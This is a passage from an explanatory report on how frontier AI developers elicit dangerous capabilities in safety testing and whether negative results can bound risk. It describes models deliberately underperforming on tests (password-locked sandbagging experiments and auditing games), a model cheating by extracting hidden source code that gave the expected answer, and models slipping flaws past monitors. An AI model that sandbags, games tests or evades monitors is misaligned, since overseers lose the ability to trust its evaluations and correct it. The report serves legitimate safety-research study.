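The Code's signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes the Commission's page on the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must comply with the AI Act another way. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, seek access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report justifying its decision to release a model, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the report seems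 thin, the Commission can ask for more, a power that readers of a system card don't have.

Some developers already report some of what the elicitation clause covers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with the Code. Its entry for Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentions flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some weapons tests, but doesn't show how well testers used these techniques.

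### Outside review

Every rule so far leaves some decisions to the testers, such as whether a failure is real or whether an attacker is realistic. An outside reviewer can question those decisions.

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to work towards public outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers would see a nearly complete version of the report and comment on its reasoning, its evidence and the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. They must know how capability tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial stake in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with its staff. Anthropic will ask for their comments within 30 days, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

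A full review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to cross its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

For elicitation, the first condition is backwards. It doesn't require a review when a model is judged to be below the threshold, yet under-elicitation does the most damage when a developer wrongly concludes that a model is below a threshold. The condition makes more sense if Anthropic's main concern is public scrutiny of its most powerful models. The company says that there are no established organisations or procedures for such reviews and calls its approach an experiment, which is a fair reason to start small. Anthropic could still start with the reports in which a negative test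 result matters most.

The policy promises reviewers the report and some answers to their questions, but not access to the model. Reviewers can notice a missing technique or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. METR raised objections of this kind to part of the February 2026 Risk Report. But reviewers who suspect a poor scaffold can't confirm it without running the model or having someone run it for them. An evaluator who worked alongside the company's testers could ask for another attempt with a different scaffold and see the result.

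Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review could catch a missed deadline, but it doesn't cover substance, so it probably wouldn't catch weak elicitation.

The Code goes further than Anthropic's policy by requiring companies to have qualified outsiders run their own evaluations, with adequate time and access, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A company that searches early and finds nobody suitable can proceed without them, but must then account for the extra uncertainty.

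### What the rules would have caught, and at what cost

The earlier cases of weak testing give a rough idea of how useful each rule would be. Nobody has applied the rules to these cases, so the table gives judgements about what a tester following each rule would probably have noticed.

| Rule | When testers may stop | What it would probably have caught | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's procedure | After fixing spurious failures and addressing all major causes, or the top five | Meta's hacking test without tools; Anthropic's tests without step-by-step reasoning | About a month for a small, experienced team |
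| UK AISI's checklist | After exhausting useful prompt techniques | Anthropic's tests without step-by-step reasoning | Pilot studies and careful records |
| Frontier Model Forum's guidance | After matching realistic attackers | Meta's test, if the testers assumed that attackers would build a scaffold | Days to a couple of weeks for a bottleneck test |
| The European Commission's Code | After using state-of-the-art methods that at least match misusers | The reported rush to test o3 | About 20 business days, plus outside evaluators |
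| Anthropic's outside review | Not specified | The 2024 claim that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low | Up to 30 days for reviewers to comment |

METR's procedure would also have helped with Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score rose sharply after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt. METR expects testers to find fixes like this, which help on every task. The procedure is less clear about small token budgets. METR counts an incorrect limit as a bug, but a tester who chose a low limit on purpose could say it was correct.

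None of the rules would reliably have predicted that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview would finish the Cooling Tower attack. Testers could have followed METR's procedure perfectly and still classified the first checkpoint's failure as real. The Code's safety margin might have covered the improvement, and its access rules would help outsiders find it after release.

Reading transcripts is likely to become the most time-consuming part of METR's approach. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would produce 355 transcripts. If half the attempts failed and each failed attempt took half an hour to read, one person would need about 89 hours. Attempts that use tens of millions of tokens would take much longer to read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests having other models search the transcripts and checking a sample of their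 findings against human judgements. This would reduce the reading time, although a model might miss the same subtle failures as a hurried tester.

Once testers have sorted the failures, publishing the results takes almost no extra work. The developer in the example could report all three scores, 40%, 65% and 80%, with the number of failures of each kind. Readers who thought the testers had been too generous or too strict could then see whether a different judgment would have changed the decision.

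## Whether elicitation can set an upper limit on capability

Even testers who fix every easy failure and keep careful records learn only what they themselves got the model to do. A developer that wants to release the model with lighter safeguards has to use those results to argue what attackers will get it to do. Developers usually argue that the testers had at least as much skill, access and time as attackers would have, so attackers would fail where the testers failed.

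A comparison between testers and attackers is a more modest claim than an upper limit on the model's capabilities, and is easier to defend. Anthropic conceded in a 2023 policy that nobody could yet set such a limit, and wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". The comparison still rests on several premises, any of which can be wrong.

### The premises

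Suppose a developer's testers take a helpful-only version of a new model, fine-tune it on break-ins, build a good scaffold and allow it five attempts at each of twenty practice networks. The model solves eight. The alarm level is ten, so the developer concludes that a criminal gang could not use the model to break into companies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how to build such an argument about hacking. The developer names an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target, such as a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer chooses proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack, and explains why a model that fails them would probably fail at the attack. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that fine-tuning must reliably bring out the abilities the tasks need, that the model must stay incapable while people use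 and modify it, and that the testers must be about as good as users at thinking of ways to cause harm.

| Premise | How it could be wrong in the example |
|---|---|
| The testers thought of the attacks that matter | The gang uses the model to trick employees into giving up their passwords |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would fail at the real attack | Some companies run old servers that are easier to break into than any practice network |
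| The testers' setup was at least as good as the attackers' | The gang builds a scaffold that nobody at the company thought of |
| Fine-tuning brought out any ability the model was hiding | The model still does badly whenever it recognises a practice network |
| Nothing important changes after the test | Tokens become so cheap that the gang can afford much longer attempts |

Elicitation bears most directly on the premise about the testers' setup. If s(e) is the model's score with setup e, the testers know the highest score among the setups they tried. That score limits what attackers can do only if

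s(a) ≤ highest s(t)

for every setup a that an attacker will use, where t ranges over the testers' setups. The testers don't have to try everything, which would be impossible. They need one setup at least as good as the best that any attacker will find.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true. If the developer is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only 0.9^5, or 59%, sure of them all. An attack could still fail if a premise is false, since the gang might build a better scaffold and still get into only nine networks. But a developer can call each premise very likely without having shown that its conclusion is very likely.

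### When testers can stand in for attackers

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety non-profit, treats testers as stand-ins for the people the developer worries about. If the model and the conditions of its use stay fixed, the developer can compare the two groups' labour and skills. The essay's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably outnumbers all such terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled.

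The 100 contractors can't improve scaffolds and fine-tuning methods as much as everyone who publishes on them. Redwood Research thinks the contractors can still stand in for the terrorists because both groups can read the same publications. This argument works as long as the contractors are still testing. If they finish in March and somebody publishes a better scaffold in June, the terrorists can use it, but the March score doesn't reflect it.

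Once a model's weights are released, the conditions of its use keep changing because anyone can keep improving a copy. A developer probably can't assemble a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) mentions that a model might also use other models released later as tools. Testers can't include those tools in an evaluation because they don't exist yet.

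Redwood Research suggests two remedies, forecasting the improvements and monitoring them. A developer that monitors treats conditions as fixed for each period, tests under a cautious version of those conditions, and tests again once scaffolds and training methods have improved. Its margin then has to cover only the gains made in one period, not those made over the model's whole life. Suppose a model solves six networks today, and outsiders' methods let it solve one more every two months. A test after six months would show it solving nine, still below the alarm level of ten, so the developer could see the trend and add safeguards. Without that test, the model could reach the alarm level two months later without the developer noticing.

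Monitoring works only if the weights are secure, because the developer must be able to act on what it finds. If the developer had released the weights, the six-month test would still show nine networks, but the developer couldn't add safeguards to other people's copies. It would have to rely on a forecast made before the release, and such forecasts have a poor record.

### When the model itself is the adversary

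The comparison with human attackers doesn't cover a model that might do harm on its own. For such a model, testers have to estimate how badly it could behave in use, and allow for the possibility that it deliberately did poorly in the test. Redwood Research treats this as a separate and harder problem.

Using a helpful-only model solves part of the problem of models holding back in tests. Helpful-only training will probably remove an aversion to all harmful tasks, because that aversion will show up throughout the training. But a model that held back on only a few strategically important tasks might keep doing so, because the training might never include those tasks.

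The developer can also fine-tune the model on the dangerous tasks. Redwood Research imagines ten such tasks, which the developer splits at random into five for training and five for the final test. If the model underperforms on only one task, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half. The model would then get no direct practice in training at doing that task properly, and its low score would look like a lack of ability.

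Human examples can also be the wrong training data. In METR's research engineering tests, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like the experts could make them perform worse. Testers could instead reward good results and let the model find its own way of working, but training can reinforce a good approach only after the model has tried it.

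Redwood Research did not think that models at the time could underperform in such a targeted way. That judgement needs checking against newer models. In its 2026 tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR observed that the model was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. This doesn't show that the model deliberately underperformed, but developers can no longer assume that a model is unaware that it is being tested.

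### Making developers defend the premises

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend assumptions like these. For an existing model, the assumptions include that the developer has thought of every relevant threat, chosen valid proxy tasks and elicited the model's capabilities adequately. For future models, they also include that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Outside experts would review the justifications.

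As in their other 2024 paper, Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify its elicitation when the risk is people misusing a model. When the risk is a model acting on its own, they say it is currently unclear how anyone could show that testers had come close enough to the limit of its capabilities.

Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, regulators could stop development if tests reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer fails to justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". The two authors believe several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so a strict regulator could halt a company whose tests had found nothing wrong. People who think the danger is great may accept that, but others could adopt the disclosure rule with a milder penalty, such as requiring the stronger safeguards whenever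 the justification is weak.

The disclosure rule is useful with either penalty because a critic can check a specific assumption, such as "We assume that no attacker will spend more than $500,000 or use more than 50 million tokens per attempt," while a general claim like "Our testers matched realistic attackers" is hard to dispute. METR's declaration that testers know of no easy way to raise the score is similar, but it covers only what the testers know. Under *Declare and Justify*, the developer would also have to explain why attackers won't know more.

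### What happens when researchers hide an ability on purpose

A developer could defend its elicitation by showing that the same methods recovered a deliberately hidden ability. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 2024. They need to hide the ability themselves, because otherwise they wouldn't know how much there was to find.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless given a password, then tried to restore their full performance without it. The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions. Most of the models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

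Fine-tuning worked very well when the researchers had good examples. On tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while the multiple-choice test took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. This helps developers, who may have few worked examples of a dangerous task.

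Poor examples were much less effective. With answers from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many examples the researchers added. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, because the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise with any model that could do a task better than the people or models supplying the examples.

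The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise a good answer. It recovered most of the performance on the two coding tasks but did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution to reinforce. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers per round and the researchers trained it on the best 64. A round would produce about 32 correct answers if each had a 5% chance of being right, but at 0.1% it would more likely than not produce none, leaving the model with nothing useful to learn from.

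Later work supports fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) found that fine-tuning brought out hidden abilities when one way of adjusting a model's internal activity did not, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). Le and colleagues developed a better adjustment method and tried it on eleven password-locked models. It recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between the locked and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning. For a model that scored 20% when locked and 70% when honest, that would mean reaching about 67% to 70.5%.

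Le and colleagues found that the locked models' accuracy stayed low until the adjustment passed a certain strength, then recovered. This complicates the rules for when to stop, because with a lock like that, ten fruitless changes to a setup could mean either that there is nothing more to find or that all ten were too weak. The right adjustment also depended on whether prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the underperformance, so a tester who doesn't know the cause may pick the wrong one.

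### An audit under time pressure

UK AISI and its partners made the exercise more realistic by not telling the testers which models were hiding some of their ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which did this, and another team of three or four people had to identify those two. The testers also had a weaker model that they knew to be honest, for comparison.

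In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release was broadly hiding its ability. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and they classified two correctly.

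Fine-tuning recovered the ability much better than these results suggest. Training on a single correct example of a test task brought out the full performance of both sandbagging models. The testers caught one this way but ran out of time before trying it on the hacking tasks, the only ones where the second model held back. After the game, the researchers found that one example would have raised the second model's score by about 35 percentage points.

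The password raised the same score by only 13 points, so the training must have added something beyond the hidden ability. The training also improved some of the honest models, which makes it hard to tell which models are sandbagging. A developer doing a rule-out evaluation doesn't need to know, because it needs only a score at least as high as the model could reach in use. An extra 22 points would make the test more cautious.

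Training the models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden capability, and training on other tasks didn't reliably expose the model that held back only on hacking. So the minimum in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which covered following instructions, using tools and refusing less, might have missed both models. Testers would need at least one good example of the dangerous task itself.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it would be with a model that hides its ability for its own reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock. Both of their sandbagging models also came from the same original model. Greenblatt and colleagues found that models trained from the start with a lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired the lock through fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural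 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a lock that also changes the model's internal representations, assuming this makes the ability harder to recover.

The experiments test only whether fine-tuning recovers what a password would reveal, so a low score could still be wrong because the model needed a better scaffold or a larger token budget. A developer could pass the password test and still make Meta's mistake of giving the model no tools.

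### Tests of covert abilities

Google DeepMind used a negative test result to argue that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests on proxy tasks showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises DeepMind for setting out the argument clearly and publishing the tests. But the reviewers couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools. If Google's staff use the model with better tools than the testers gave it, the tests may understate how stealthy it can be.

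*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this objection directly. The safety case it examines, for a company named RobotCorp, builds on Google DeepMind's argument. One unresolved doubt, which the paper rates "High", is that scaffolds, tools, memory and accumulated context may add stealth that the tested model lacked. It also points out that the claims about stealth and awareness rest on the same kind of proxy test.

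That overlap can reduce the protection that comes from needing both abilities. If each claim that the model lacks an ability has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one claim is right is 99%. If one weakness in the method would make both wrong, that chance could be as low as 90%.

The outside reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 bad code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure involved concealment. But both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss falls short of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as their financial measure of severe harm, which weakens the examples. Still, if one bad change can do that much damage, better elicitation of stealth won't fix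 the flaw in the argument.

### Three answers for one model

Even a careful evaluator may not get a usable number. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate (AISI uses 80%). OpenAI gave METR access to the model's unedited reasoning and to both the final version and one without guardrails. But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

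METR's estimate depended on how it scored those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Assuming a 40-hour week, the estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of work. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five years.

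None of the three ways to score cheating runs is clearly right. A run in which the model cheats shows little about whether it could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Excluding these runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. More attempts wouldn't settle how to score the cheating, but clearer instructions might reduce it, since METR thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

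METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. METR's conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on comparisons with other models, and tests may have under-elicited those models too. METR also warns readers not to treat its report as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information.

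### When a rough answer is enough

Developers can reply that they only need to know enough to choose safeguards, which doesn't require an upper limit on capability or the proof of inability that some critics demand. They can also watch how people use the model and act cautiously when they are unsure. OpenAI already calls its scores lower bounds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stronger safeguards to models when they couldn't rule out dangerous capabilities.

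This is right when every plausible score leads to the same decision. METR estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. Despite that wide range, METR judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for the dangers METR was considering. A more precise estimate probably wouldn't have changed that judgment.

Working safeguards also let a developer rely less on the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a gang could use its model for serious attacks, and that its safeguards would stop the gang 95% of the time. If these probabilities are independent, there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough and the safeguards fail. To reach 1% through the test alone, the developer would have to be 99% sure that its testers had drawn out as much capability as the gang could. That means being about 99.8% sure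 of each of the five premises, and no published evaluation comes close to supporting that much confidence.

The RobotCorp analysis reaches a similar conclusion about covert abilities. Many of the doubts it lists would defeat the safety case if the company relied only on the model's inability, but they matter less because oversight and other safeguards provide most of its support. It even says there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first, but not as their main argument in the long run.

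Developers who rely on safeguards still need good elicitation, because testers use it to check the safeguards too. In one of Redwood Research's examples, testers have a model try to slip security flaws in code past monitors, then estimate how many would get through in real use. If the testers elicit only clumsy attempts, the monitoring will look better than it is. The 1% figure above would then be too low, since the same weak methods could make the model look incapable and the safeguards look effective.

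The reply is also weaker when a company can't correct a mistake. If the hypothetical developer publishes the weights because the score was eight, it can't recall them, so it is relying on nobody finding two more networks for as long as people keep copies.
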